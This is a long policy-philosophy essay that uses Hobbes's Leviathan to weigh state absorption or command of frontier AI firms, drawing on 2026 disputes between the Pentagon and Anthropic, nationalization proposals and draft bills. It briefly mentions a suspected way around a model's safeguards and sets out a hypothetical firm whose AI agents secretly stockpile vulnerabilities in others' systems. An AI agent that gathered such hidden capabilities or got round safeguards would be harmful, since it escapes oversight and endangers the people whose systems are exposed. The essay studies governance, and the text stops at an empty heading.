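# Hobbes and the Control of Frontier AI: Should the State Absorb AI Firms, or Is an AI-Empowered State the Greater Danger?

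## What did Hobbes argue, and why does it bear on AI firms?

Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) was an English philosopher who argued that people can live in peace only under a single authority with the final say on everything that affects their common safety. He called the holder of that authority the sovereign, and made the case at greatest length in *Leviathan* (1651). His method, which asks what political order free and equal people would agree to, became known as social contract theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy*, however, later philosophers have mostly used his conclusion, an "undivided and unlimited" sovereign, as a foil for more palatable views.

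A handful of private firms build the most capable AI systems, which governments want for espionage and defence. In 2026, politicians and writers in the United States proposed that the state should own those firms, or at least command them. Hobbes's reasoning seems to favour such proposals, but it also seems to leave nobody able to restrain the state afterwards.

Hobbes wrote in response to the English Civil War. King Charles I and Parliament had quarrelled for years over money and who had the final say. In 1626, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Hobbes*, Parliament refused Charles funds for a war, and he forced his subjects to lend him money instead. Fighting began in 1642, and in 1649 the victors beheaded the king. Hobbes thought the English would never have split into armies if most of them had not come to believe that the powers of government were divided between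 King, Lords and Commons. When he wrote that passage, he was still looking forward to "the next return of peace".

### From equality to war

Hobbes begins with people living without a government, a condition now known as the state of nature. He grants that some are stronger or quicker than others, but nobody is far enough ahead to be safe, since the weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plot or by joining with others under the same threat. He finds people even more equal in mental ability, arguing half-jokingly that almost everyone is content with his own share of wisdom, and that there is no better sign of an even distribution. His premise is that everyone is vulnerable, so no single person can count on mastering the rest. He had no reason to ask whether a ruler armed with AI could do so.

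Hobbes argues that people of roughly equal ability have roughly equal hopes, so they come to want the same things. They then fight for three reasons: competition leads them to fight for gain, diffidence (by which Hobbes means distrust) for safety, and glory for reputation, even over "a word, a smile, a different opinion". Distrust is the most important of the three. A farmer who cannot tell whether his neighbours mean to attack does best to strike first, and to keep subduing others until no one is left with the power to endanger him. Even people who would gladly live within modest bounds have to act this way, because a few others enjoy conquest for its own sake and would overrun anyone who only defended themselves.

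The result is a war of every man against every man. By war Hobbes meant any stretch of time in which everyone knows that others are ready to fight, even if no battle takes place. He compared it to foul weather, which is an inclination to rain over many days. Nobody plants or builds, because nobody can expect to keep the fruits, and life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short". Nothing counts as unjust either, because without a common power there is no law to break. Hobbes doubted that the whole world had ever lived like this at once. As evidence for his account, he pointed to countries that had sunk into civil war, to kings who face one another like gladiators, and to the reader's own habit of locking doors at night even in a country with laws and armed officers.

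Scholars still disagree about what drives the collapse. People may be too short-sighted to see where their quarrels lead, or a few proud and spiteful people may ruin things for everybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a third reading, in which everyone is rational but caught in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does best by a choice that leaves all of them worse off. This reading is the easiest to apply outside seventeenth-century England because it requires only mutual fear and the lack of a judge, which can both exist between organisations as well as between people.

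### The covenant and authorisation

Hobbes argues that in the state of nature each person has a right to do anything he judges necessary to survive. Peace requires people to lay that right down, but Hobbes thinks nobody has to do so while others keep theirs, since he would make himself prey. Promises alone cannot assure people that others will lay down their right too, because "covenants, without the sword, are but words". There has to be a power strong enough to punish whoever breaks them. Hobbes judges whether a group is large enough for safety by comparing it with the enemy it fears, not by a fixed measure, so the strength that peace requires rises with the strength of possible attackers.

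People create that power by making a covenant with one another. Each person in effect tells every other "I authorise and give up my right of governing myself" to this man or this assembly, provided that you do the same. The sovereign is not a party to the agreement and so cannot break it. Hobbes leaves him out because, if the ruler had made promises and his subjects disagreed about whether he had broken them, no judge would have authority over them all, and they would again have to settle the dispute by force.

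Hobbes uses "authorise" here in a technical sense, which he explains in the sixteenth chapter, *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*. An actor speaks or acts for another person, and the author is the person who owns those words and actions, much as people own goods. An agent's contracts bind the person who commissioned him, but only within the limits of the commission. Subjects give their sovereign a commission with no such limits, so they own everything he does. This is also how a crowd becomes a state. Its members have no single will, and they count as one person only because one representative acts for all of them. Hobbes concludes that a sovereign may behave wickedly but cannot, strictly speaking, wrong a subject, because the subject would be complaining of his own act.

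### The rights of the sovereign

In chapter 18 Hobbes derives twelve rights from the covenant. Five of them shield the sovereign from his subjects. They may not replace him without his leave; he cannot forfeit his power by breach of contract; those who voted against him must accept him like the rest; nothing he does counts as an injury to them; and they may not punish him or put him to death. The other seven are powers of government. The sovereign:

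- judges which doctrines endanger peace, who may address the public and which books may appear;
- makes the rules of property;
- decides all legal disputes;
- makes war and peace, commands the army and raises the money to pay for it;
- chooses counsellors, ministers, magistrates and officers;
- rewards and punishes;
- grants titles and ranks.

Hobbes argues that these powers depend on one another. If a sovereign gives up the army, nobody will enforce his courts' judgments, and if he gives up taxation, he cannot pay the army. But Hobbes thinks a sovereign can give up lesser powers, such as coining money or buying first in markets, and still protect his people. Much of the argument about AI is over whether control of a powerful model is more like the power to coin money or the command of an army.

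Hobbes opposed limiting the sovereign's power as well as dividing it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs his argument against limits as a regress. If a constitution limits what the ruler may do, someone has to judge whether he has overstepped. If each subject judges, they will disagree and perhaps fight. If a court judges and some further body can overrule it, the same question arises about that body. If no body can overrule the court, the court is the true sovereign.

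Hobbes preferred monarchy, partly because one man can take advice in secret and cannot quarrel with himself, but he held that a sovereign assembly has exactly the same power, and that a king whom an assembly can limit is only its minister. A modern republic could therefore satisfy his theory if some elected body held final authority, though it is much less clear who the sovereign would be under a constitution that deliberately splits authority.

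Hobbes expected the objection that subjects of so unlimited a power would be miserable. He replied that the harms of even the worst government are slight beside those of civil war, and that rulers gain nothing by weakening their subjects, because they draw their own strength from their subjects' vigour. The second premise may or may not hold once rulers have AI. Hobbes also held that nobody can give up the right to resist those who come to kill, wound or imprison him, since people enter the covenant to stay alive, and that the duty to obey ends when protection ends. Bishop Bramhall, a contemporary, thought this conceded so much that he called the book a "Rebell's Catechism", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. His charge is easy to overstate, because Hobbes leaves subjects a liberty to resist but no institution through which to do it, so its value depends largely on their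 physical ability to resist.

### From Leviathan to the AI companies

Hobbes wrote nothing about artificial intelligence. The nearest he came is the introduction to *Leviathan*, where he asks why clockwork automata should not count as having artificial life, then compares the state to such a machine, calling it an "artificial man" whose soul is sovereignty and whose death is civil war. He had no theory of machines that reason, or of private companies that own them. Every application of his work to AI firms is therefore an inference, and anyone who draws it has to show that his premises still hold when the sovereign's possible rival is a company whose strength lies in software.

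A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models of its time. The usual American examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model more exactly, as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places extra duties on developers with annual revenues above $500 million. Computing power is only a stand-in for what a model can do, and the law requires a state department to review the definitions every year.

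Those who expect such models to matter to state power point first to computer security. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public, giving access only to selected organisations, because the model is good at finding exploitable flaws in software. Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026), relays reports that the US National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that AI models are now tools "of global and national strategic consequence". Amodei has a commercial interest in saying so, and not everyone in the industry describes AI this way. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, objects to comparisons between AI chips and atomic bombs, since the same chips run video games and medical imaging. The reports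 about the agency, if accurate, matter more than either executive's opinion because they concern what a state already does with the technology.

In 2026 the US government had Anthropic temporarily restrict access to another of its models, Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5, because of a suspected way around its safeguards. The company replied that the problem was too limited to justify broad restrictions. Triolo asks who had the right to decide whether to release such a model, and finds that officials, cloud providers and the company had improvised an answer. Hobbes argued that conflict begins when a dispute has no agreed judge.

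### Two dangers

One danger is that an AI company becomes a rival power inside the state, able to refuse the government or make the public serve its own ends. Hobbes had rivals like this in mind when he compared corporations to worms in a body. The opposite danger is that a state commands frontier AI and people inside and outside the government can no longer resist it.

Amodei has warned about both AI companies and the state. In a passage quoted in January by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he ranked AI companies next after authoritarian governments as a source of risk. He wrote that they control the data centres and the expertise, and that some have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users, whom they could "brainwash" through their products. The warning is somewhat more credible because he runs an AI company, but the passage describes what companies could do and gives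 no example of one doing it. In the later essay, he warned that a fully automated drone army would obey an unlawful order that trained soldiers might object to, and that a state surveillance system could work out the most private details of every citizen's life from information that is already widely available.

The obvious remedy for either danger makes the other worse. A government that ends the AI companies' independence acquires their capacities, but if the public keeps the government away from AI, those capacities stay with a few executives.

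### Absorption and subordination

Proposals for state control come in two forms. Under absorption, the state owns or directly manages a frontier AI developer. Under subordination, the developer stays private, but the state makes the final decisions about what it may build, refuse and sell.

State ownership of a firm and a firm's duty to obey the state are easy to confuse, but they can have quite different effects on who has the final say, which is Hobbes's question. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* moves from the failings of state-owned enterprises to "lesser forms of government control", on the ground that these breed similar problems. They may well breed similar favouritism and waste, but they can still differ in who has the final say. Triolo comes closer to Hobbes's question when he complains that the word "nationalization"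 hides the real issues, which he takes to be custody of the models, access to them and authority over their release. He treats formal seizure as only the most extreme of a long range of controls.

In late 2026, some writers clearly called for the state to absorb AI firms. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argued that oligarchs cannot be left in control of what he considers a weapon of mass destruction. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argues that if the companies fail financially, the government should turn them into national laboratories under democratic control. Amodei proposes a narrow kind of subordination, in which the government could block a model that outside testers found too dangerous, but only for four named risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. The executive order that President Trump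 signed on 2 June 2026 stops short of subordination. It asks companies to submit advanced models for a 30-day government review before release, but they are free to decline, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*.

Ownership of a firm can also be separated from control of it. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in the same week that the largest AI firms hand half their stock to a public fund, and Lichtenberg notes that the plan included voting rights and board seats. Without those, the public would receive dividends but have no say in how the firms were run. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, describes how a government might instead gain control without owning most of a company. In November 2026, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion, under a structure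 in which two special shares carry control of the company but no claim on its profits. One lets a trust appoint most of the board, and the other gives a founders' company 50.1 per cent of the votes. A government that seized only those two shares might owe far less than $1.4 trillion in compensation, although Porcaro expects lawsuits, sceptical judges and perhaps the departure of many engineers. Such a seizure would still be absorption, because the state would run the company directly, even though private investors would still own nearly all of its value.

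## Why would a Hobbesian object to an independent AI developer?

Every form of control described so far, from a voluntary review to the seizure of two special shares, requires a reason for the state to interfere with AI companies. Hobbes offers several in chapter 29 of *Leviathan*, where he compares the internal causes of a state's collapse to diseases of the body. In chapter 22, he adds rules for the groups that people form inside a state. A Hobbesian can use these two chapters to build a serious case against independent AI developers, but its strength depends on facts about the companies that reading Hobbes cannot settle.

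### The diseases of a state

Hobbes thought divided power was one of the deadliest diseases of a state, because "powers divided mutually destroy each other". One of his examples is a church that claims a "ghostly" authority alongside the civil one. If priests may declare what counts as sin while the king declares what counts as law, every subject has two masters and cannot obey both when they disagree. Hobbes also objected to governments in which one man commands the army, an assembly controls taxation, and laws need the consent of both and of a third body. He said that this arrangement, which its admirers called mixed monarchy, was really three factions, and he compared it to a man he had seen with another man growing out of his side.

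An AI company also sets rules for how customers may use its models, and when the customer is a government, these can look like a church's canons. The resemblance is weak as long as the government can switch to another company. A believer who feared damnation had no other church to turn to, but a ministry that dislikes one company's terms may find another with looser ones.

Hobbes counted two beliefs about conscience among the gravest dangers to a state: that each private person is the judge of good and evil actions, and that it is always a sin to act against one's conscience. He replied that conscience is only a person's judgment, which may be wrong, and that in a state the law is the "public conscience" that everyone has already agreed to follow. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow any lawful use of its models. The company would not give up two exceptions, for mass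 surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The German broadcaster DW quoted Amodei's answer: "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request". Hobbes would have objected to this appeal to conscience, though his rules may still permit the refusal itself.

Hobbes classed great private wealth among the state's lesser diseases, "not so great" but still worth noting. When monopolies gather the state's treasure into a few private hands, he wrote, the result is like pleurisy, in which blood collects in the lining of the chest and inflames it. Anthropic closed a funding round in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion, Scientific American reported, and the valuation it sought in November was more than three times as high. Those sums measure what investors expect the company to earn, not treasure diverted from the state, and Anthropic has strong competitors. But Hein Jessen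 (2012) argues in *The State of the Company* that Hobbes's objection to monopolies was more political than economic, because whoever controlled the state's revenue might become too powerful for the sovereign. That objection could apply to a very rich company even in a competitive market.

Hobbes also feared a subject with a popular following, because people come to follow an ambitious man "of whose virtues and designs they have no knowledge". Julius Caesar, for example, won over his army and then made himself master of both Senate and people. Hobbes thought republics more exposed to this danger than monarchies, because an army is so large that it can easily believe it is the people. AI companies have enormous numbers of users, and Amodei thinks the companies could influence them, but consulting a chatbot every day is far from being willing to fight for the company that made it. Hobbes also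 makes an exception where the state has "very good caution of his fidelity", meaning a reliable guarantee of the popular subject's loyalty.

### How much the worms mattered to Hobbes

The passage that critics of corporations like to quote also concerns one of the lesser diseases of a commonwealth. Hobbes complains of towns large enough to man and pay for a great army by themselves, and in the same sentence of the great number of corporations, which he calls "lesser commonwealths in the bowels of a greater" and compares to worms in a man's entrails. His description of corporations as commonwealths is easy, perhaps too easy, to apply to the AI Amodei expects, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

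Hobbes was probably thinking of towns. Pettigrew (2015), in *Corporate Constitutionalism and the Dialogue between the Global and Local*, reads the line as an attack on municipal corporations, and Hoye (2024), in *Sovereignty as a Vocation in Hobbes's Leviathan*, notes that Hobbes changed "corporations" to "incorporated towns" in the Latin edition. Hoye considers the attack serious and central to the book. Hobbes had given corporations only a few paragraphs in his earlier works, but in *Leviathan* he devoted a long chapter to subordinate groups and insisted that they exist only by the sovereign's permission. He had also met resistance from a town himself in 1640, when the burgesses of Derby refused to have him as their member of Parliament because they distrusted his royalism. His patron, the Earl of Newcastle, later advised Charles II that "every corporation is a petty free state against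 monarchy".

Hein Jessen reads the line more widely, because Hobbes elsewhere uses "corporation" for a company of merchants. But Hein Jessen admits that companies and colonies play only a small part in *Leviathan*. He thinks Hobbes considered corporations dangerous once they could raise an army and so become independent. London, the greatest of the city corporations, had supported Parliament in the civil war.

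Hoye's argument is persuasive about boroughs, but it gives only limited support for applying Hobbes's worm metaphor to an AI company, which has no militia and sends no members to a legislature. Hobbes also compared lawful groups within the state to its muscles, so he did not think every such group was a parasite. A Hobbesian critic of AI companies would do better to start with the division of sovereign power, which Hobbes considered among the greatest dangers, and ask whether a company could hold a share of that power.

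### The argument in four steps

Hobbes never wrote the argument out in this form, but his premises suggest it:

1. Peace needs a power that overawes every subject.
2. A subject who can match the force the state relies on, or withhold it, defeats that power.
3. Frontier AI gives its maker such a force.
4. So the maker may not hold it independently of the sovereign.

Hobbes's own examples make step 1 look too strong. England survived both Henry II's quarrel with Archbishop Thomas Becket and the barons' rebellion against King John. Rome lasted for centuries although neither the Senate nor the people held the whole power. A safer version of the premise is that, without an authority able to overawe everyone, peace depends on the restraint of those who could break it. Hobbes would not have relied on anyone's restraint to keep a country at peace. But the safer version shows only that a powerful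 company is a risk for the state to reduce, not that the company's independence has already begun to dissolve the state.

Hobbes blames the strength of Becket and the barons on earlier kings who had given away powers that a sovereign needs, sometimes hoping to recover them later. When a ruler takes such a power back, he appears to commit an injustice even if public safety requires it, and foreign rulers are glad to help whoever resists, as the Pope helped Becket and the French helped the barons. A government that lets AI companies set their own terms while AI matters little may likewise provoke resentment if it takes back control once AI matters a great deal. Anthropic said that, to its knowledge, its two exceptions had not so far held back the armed forces' adoption of its models. If so, the military had been using the models under those exceptions before the Pentagon demanded their removal,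 and the demand was likely to look like a broken bargain whether or not it was one.

Step 2 combines two claims. One, that a sovereign cannot overawe a subject with an equal army, is almost true by definition. The other, about withholding, needs more support, and Hobbes provides it in his attack on mixed monarchy. He describes the power to raise money as the state's power to feed itself and says that divided governments are most often in danger for lack of such nourishment. Parliament, for example, had no army of its own when it drove Charles I to forced loans by withholding money.

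Refusing to supply the state makes someone its rival only if the state can neither easily get the thing elsewhere nor easily compel them to provide it. A baker who refuses to sell to the king is not a rival, because the king can buy bread from another baker or force this one to sell.

### Rivals or suppliers?

Whether step 3 is true depends on the companies, and those of late 2026 do not rival the American state in force. None commands an army. They depend on electricity, land and courts that the state controls or regulates, and officials can arrest their executives. When the government wanted access to Fable 5 restricted, Anthropic objected but complied. Models that find exploitable flaws in software come closest to a private weapon, because a company could use them without recruiting soldiers. But a company that could damage a state this way would still be far from able to replace it. No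 AI company can offer the public the protection that, for Hobbes, justifies obedience.

The companies come closer to being suppliers that the state cannot replace. Anthropic's Claude was the first model that the US military allowed to handle classified data, according to Common Dreams. In March 2026 Axios reported that some federal officials privately still wanted Claude for warfighting and cyber defence, and believed that Anthropic was a big reason for an American lead of probably six to twelve months. But the Pentagon had already signed an agreement with xAI, and Common Dreams relayed a report that it was close to one with Google. Compact's *Big Tech's War on Democracy* observes that the government's leverage depends partly on whether another company, perhaps OpenAI, can take Anthropic's place, or whether officials decide that Anthropic's technology gives them an indispensable edge.

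The officials in the Axios report are anonymous, and people who want to keep a product have a reason to call it essential. Even if they are right, they are describing a lead of months. A leading AI company in late 2026 is therefore best described as a supplier that the state could replace at some loss. That loss would be greatest in a war, when a few months might matter a great deal. A company could therefore be an ordinary contractor one year and something like Charles's Parliament the next without changing its behaviour.

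Pentagon officials threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would restrict its use in government work. They also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that they thought could give the military wider authority over the company's products. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called the threats "inherently contradictory" because one treats the company as a danger and the other treats its model, Claude, as essential. A Hobbesian would see no contradiction between these views, since a supplier that the state cannot command is dangerous precisely because the state needs it. The threats do conflict as remedies, because excluding a company makes sense only if others can replace it, and if they can, there is much less reason to compel it.

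A state that can replace any single AI developer may be unable to replace all of them at once. If every frontier developer agreed to refuse the same military use, the Pentagon would have no other supplier. Hobbes thought leagues among subjects mostly unnecessary, because the state already protects them all, and unlawful if their purpose was evil or unknown to the state. A Hobbesian might therefore worry more about an industry-wide code of ethics than about one obstinate company, even if the code were much milder than that company's own rules.

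### A firm with a million agents

Hobbes's rule on private servants offers a way to judge when a company's AI counts as a private force. In chapter 22 he says that if a man keeps more servants than the government of his estate and his lawful business require, "it is faction, and unlawful", because a man who has the state's protection does not need a private force. He was thinking of families that had fought private wars with one another.

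Suppose a company runs a million AI agents, copies of a model that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Of these, 900,000 work for paying customers and 60,000 do the company's own research and accounting. The remaining 40,000 search other people's software for flaws and store what they find.

Hobbes's rule against surplus servants may apply to AI agents, even though he was writing about men and agents could be seen as tools, like looms. He forbade surplus servants because they amount to private force, and agents that can break into computers supply force of a kind. If the rule does apply, it easily permits the first 960,000 agents. Hobbes sets no maximum and allows a bigger business more servants, so the number of agents matters little, however alarming it sounds.

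The other 40,000 look like retainers. The company could reply that it needs them for defence, because foreign hackers want to steal its models and the state has not stopped them. This reply is partly fair, since Hobbes forbids private force on the assumption that public protection works. It would justify agents that search the company's own systems for weaknesses, but it is much harder to see how it would justify keeping a secret store of weaknesses in everyone else's systems.

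However, this rule works less well for AI agents than for human servants. A lord who wanted to turn ploughmen into soldiers had to arm them, train them and persuade them to fight. The company might move its 900,000 working agents to a different task with one instruction, so their lawful employment in the morning is little evidence of what they will do in the afternoon. Hobbes's warning about private people who join their strength is more useful here. He says their union is unjust if their intent is evil, and "dangerous to the public, and unjustly concealed" if their intent is unknown. The concealment is part of the offence, and a company could address that part by letting officials see what its agents are doing.

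Officials who can see the agents may still be unable to stop them. Hobbes discusses a similar problem with crowds. A thousand people may sign a petition, but if a thousand come to deliver it they are a tumult, because one or two would be enough. He adds that a gathering becomes unlawful when the officers present cannot suppress it and bring its members to justice, not when it reaches a fixed number. By that standard, a million agents in a few buildings that the authorities can disconnect are less troubling than ten thousand copies on machines that nobody has located. This stretches the test beyond its original purpose, but it still compares private strength with the state's, as Hobbes habitually did.

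### Refusal: rebellion or liberty?

A company that only declines to sell uses no force, and Hobbes leaves subjects more freedom to refuse than his reputation suggests. He calls the doctrine that private people judge good and evil seditious where the law has decided the matter, but he accepts it as true, even under a government, in cases "not determined by the law." A refusal to serve is therefore rebellion if the law commands the service, and lawful liberty otherwise.

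In February 2026 the Pentagon said that it would contract only with AI companies that accepted any lawful use. This was a condition of doing business, and a merchant who turns down a buyer's conditions breaks no law. Anthropic's reply, *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, acknowledged that the choice of contractors was "the Department's prerogative", and Amodei accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions. On those terms, Anthropic's refusal falls within the liberty that Hobbes allows.

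The threat to use the Defense Production Act makes the answer less certain. If the Act lets the government force a company to remove safeguards from its product, the law was never quite silent; officials had not used it. Once they gave a valid order under the Act, a company that still refused on grounds of conscience would be acting on the doctrine that Hobbes called poison.

Even then, Hobbes might allow a company to refuse the state. In chapter 21 of *Leviathan*, he says that a man ordered to fight may in many cases refuse without injustice, for instance if he supplies a capable soldier in his place, but not when the state needs everyone who can bear arms. By analogy, a company has a stronger claim to refuse when a rival can do the same work, so the company whose refusal would matter most, one with no equal, has the weakest claim.

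Some of Anthropic's reasons for its two exceptions would have troubled Hobbes more than others. Anthropic said that fully autonomous weapons were not yet reliable and would put American troops and civilians at risk, the sort of judgment any manufacturer makes about its own product. But Amodei also said that in a narrow set of cases AI can "undermine, rather than defend ...". There he was acting as a private citizen on his own judgment of what is good for the public. Hobbes could call the refusal lawful and still dislike the example it set, because other subjects might learn from it to weigh the state's commands against their own opinions.

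Step 4 follows only to the extent that step 3 holds, and in 2026 step 3 holds in part. The makers of frontier AI cannot match the state, but some of them could hurt it by refusing to supply it. A state is therefore justified in ending its dependence on any one company. It could take command of the company or make sure it always has another supplier. Buying from several rivals would probably cost less, but Hobbes would not have fully approved, because he complained about the number of corporations as well as the size of towns.

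## Does the objection call for state ownership, or only for obedience?

Hobbes complained about corporations, but he never proposed that the state abolish or own them. In chapter 22 of *Leviathan* he sorts the organised groups inside a state by who creates them. The sovereign creates bodies politic, such as a chartered trading company or an assembly that governs a colony. Subjects form private groups among themselves, and Hobbes considers these lawful as long as the state allows them. His examples of unlawful groups are gangs of beggars and thieves, and groups that use a foreigner's authority to build a party against the state.

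### Charters and their limits

A body politic must obey the laws that bind every subject. It must also keep within its letters patent, a document under the sovereign's seal that sets out the body's business and when and where it may act. Hobbes thought these limits had to be written because such bodies' businesses differ too much for anyone to remember what each may do. Ordinary law settles whatever the letters leave out.

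If a single director does something that neither the letters nor the law permits, Hobbes holds him alone responsible. If an assembly does it, those who voted for it are responsible, so Hobbes advises dissenters to have their protest recorded. The sovereign may fine the body, dissolve it or take back its letters, and Hobbes compares the last two penalties to execution. A company may not judge its own quarrels. A member with a complaint against it goes to the sovereign's judges, because the company is only his fellow subject.

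American AI companies have charters too, but state governments grant them to almost anyone who files the papers, and the charters seldom restrict what a company may do. By Hobbes's rule, ordinary law then has to settle nearly everything, but in 2026 there was little federal law on frontier models. A government could remedy that without buying shares, by writing stricter charters or fuller laws.

Hobbes also objects to the terms of merchant companies' charters. A company with the sole right to trade with a foreign country is the only buyer of English goods for export there and the only seller of that country's goods in England. Hobbes calls this a double monopoly, which lets the company pay English producers little and charge English customers a lot. But he thinks such companies would be "very profitable for a commonwealth" if their members acted as one body abroad and competed freely at home.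 This objection does not apply to an AI company with strong domestic rivals.

Hobbes had first-hand experience of these companies. Bauer (2024) recounts in *Hobbes, Cavendish, and the Bermuda Company* that his patron, William Cavendish, gave him a share in the Virginia Company in June 1622. The records list Hobbes at 37 meetings over the next two years, and Bauer thinks he attended more. Bauer also finds Hobbes's view of monopolies more balanced than most readers suppose. In *Behemoth*, his later history of the civil war, Hobbes blamed Parliament for abolishing all monopolies and leaving the kingdom "without money".

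Hobbes also saw a king fail to control a company. In 1620 James I tried to impose a leader on the Virginia Company, and its shareholders resisted. He then asked only that they not choose Sir Edwin Sandys, an opponent from Parliament, but Sandys had an ally elected and kept directing the company behind the scenes. In May 1623 Sandys, Cavendish and two colleagues were under house arrest. The crown forced the company into liquidation the following year, and Virginia became a royal colony. Hobbes drew no explicit lesson from this in *Leviathan*, but it is a clear case of a state absorbing a company after failing to make it obey.

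Hobbes advises rulers to use restraint. In chapter 30, *Of the Office of the Sovereign Representative*, he compares laws to hedges, which people plant "not to stop travellers, but to keep them in their way". He says a law the people do not need is not a good law, even if it benefits the sovereign, and he calls unnecessary laws "traps for money". This supports choosing the lightest form of control that works. But for Hobbes, only the sovereign judges what the people need, and he says in the same chapter that the sovereign must not give up any power essential to peace.

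### Whose property?

Ownership matters less for Hobbes than in the modern debate because he thinks the sovereign has a right to use all property anyway. In chapter 24 he argues that without a state, people hold only what they can keep by force. The sovereign creates property by dividing up the land and enforcing the division, so an owner may keep every other subject off his land, but not the sovereign. In chapter 29 Hobbes lists the belief that owners may exclude the sovereign among the doctrines that destroy states, because a ruler could not defend his subjects without a claim on their goods. Even if he takes property out of greed, his subjects may not accuse him of injustice.

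A Hobbesian government could therefore rightfully command an AI company without owning it. Buying the shares might make control easier, but it would add nothing to the government's right to command the company.

Hobbes even doubted that a state should live on property of its own. He called it "in vain" to set aside enough public land to pay for the state's defence, because sooner or later a careless ruler would sell the land or stake the proceeds on a long war. A state also cannot fix its expenses in advance, since they depend partly on its neighbours' appetites. Hobbes notes that William the Conqueror reserved land for himself, but he and his successors still taxed everyone else's.

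American law gives owners a claim against the state itself. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" for private property it seizes, though Porcaro notes that the clause does not otherwise limit what the government can take. He imagines a company with 100 million shares at $2 each. The government could seize the whole company for $200 million, or 51 per cent of it for $102 million and still choose the directors. The remaining shareholders might sue, arguing that the government had in effect taken their shares too, but their case would be weaker if the government kept running the business much as before.

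A president might also need approval from Congress to seize a firm. Porcaro cites *Youngstown*, the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. American judges can therefore decide both the price of a seizure and whether the president may carry it out. Hobbes would have said this puts a judge above the sovereign.

Even so, the Takings Clause protects a company's value better than its independence. Porcaro thinks that if the government seized only Anthropic's two controlling shares, the ordinary shareholders might have a surprisingly weak claim to compensation. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may already put its stated purpose ahead of profit. Other AI companies also separate voting control from financial ownership. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI holds only 26 per cent of its stock but appoints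 the entire board.

### From general law to compulsion

If the right to command does not depend on ownership, a Hobbesian has to compare forms of control by asking who makes the final decision, who can revoke the arrangement and whether the state could enforce it.

The lightest form is a general law. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of one, which Axios described in *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Trahan's office, large frontier developers would have to publish plans for dealing with catastrophic risks and follow them, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits. Those that failed to comply could face fines and court orders. Congress would write the rules and could repeal them, but each company would still decide what to build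 and whether to sell it to the army. The state could enforce such a law through its existing courts if officials learned of a breach.

Mandatory testing before release gives the state more information, but not necessarily more control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would have to evaluate models before release. The centre could not block a model, and a developer could release one if the evaluation missed its deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would bind developers only in proportion to the centre's capacity. If the centre lacked the staff and tools to finish on time, a developer could wait for the deadline to pass and then release its model.

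A government could also regulate the company as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest that a law might cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They think laws that select models by the computing power used to train them will miss important ones. OpenAI's small o1-mini, for example, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but a 2024 California bill would almost certainly not have covered it. A company might also create dangers that do not come from any particular model, by guarding a powerful algorithm badly or failing to notice an employee sabotaging its systems. American regulators already oversee banks as whole institutions, because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight.

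This is the modern proposal closest to letters patent, which also govern a particular body and its whole business. But Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on how strict the rules should be, and that determines whether the company or the state has final authority. The company keeps it if it only has to report what it does, but not if it needs a licence, which the state can withdraw much as Hobbes's sovereign could take back a charter. The state could probably enforce the withdrawal, because frontier models run in large data centres that officials can find.

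Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three federal proposals, none of them law, that would create a regulator able to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to a licence, since developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast the models' capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, while a lead in the industry may last only months.

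Evaluators inside a company would largely answer Hobbes's complaint about concealed strength. The regulator, not the evaluators, would have the final say, and Congress could remove the evaluators by changing the law. But enforcement would depend on whether the evaluators understood what they saw, and even with full access they might need the company's own engineers to explain it.

The Defense Production Act, which Pentagon officials threatened to use against Anthropic, goes beyond supervision. Its best-known power lets the president require a company to fill government orders before anyone else's. It is much less clear that this power covers a product the company does not sell, such as a model without its usual safeguards. The president could withdraw an order at any time, Congress must periodically renew most of the Act's powers, and a company could ask the courts to rule on what the Act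 permits. An order would also work better for a finished model than for the next one, because engineers have to be willing to build the next one well.

### Shares and seizure

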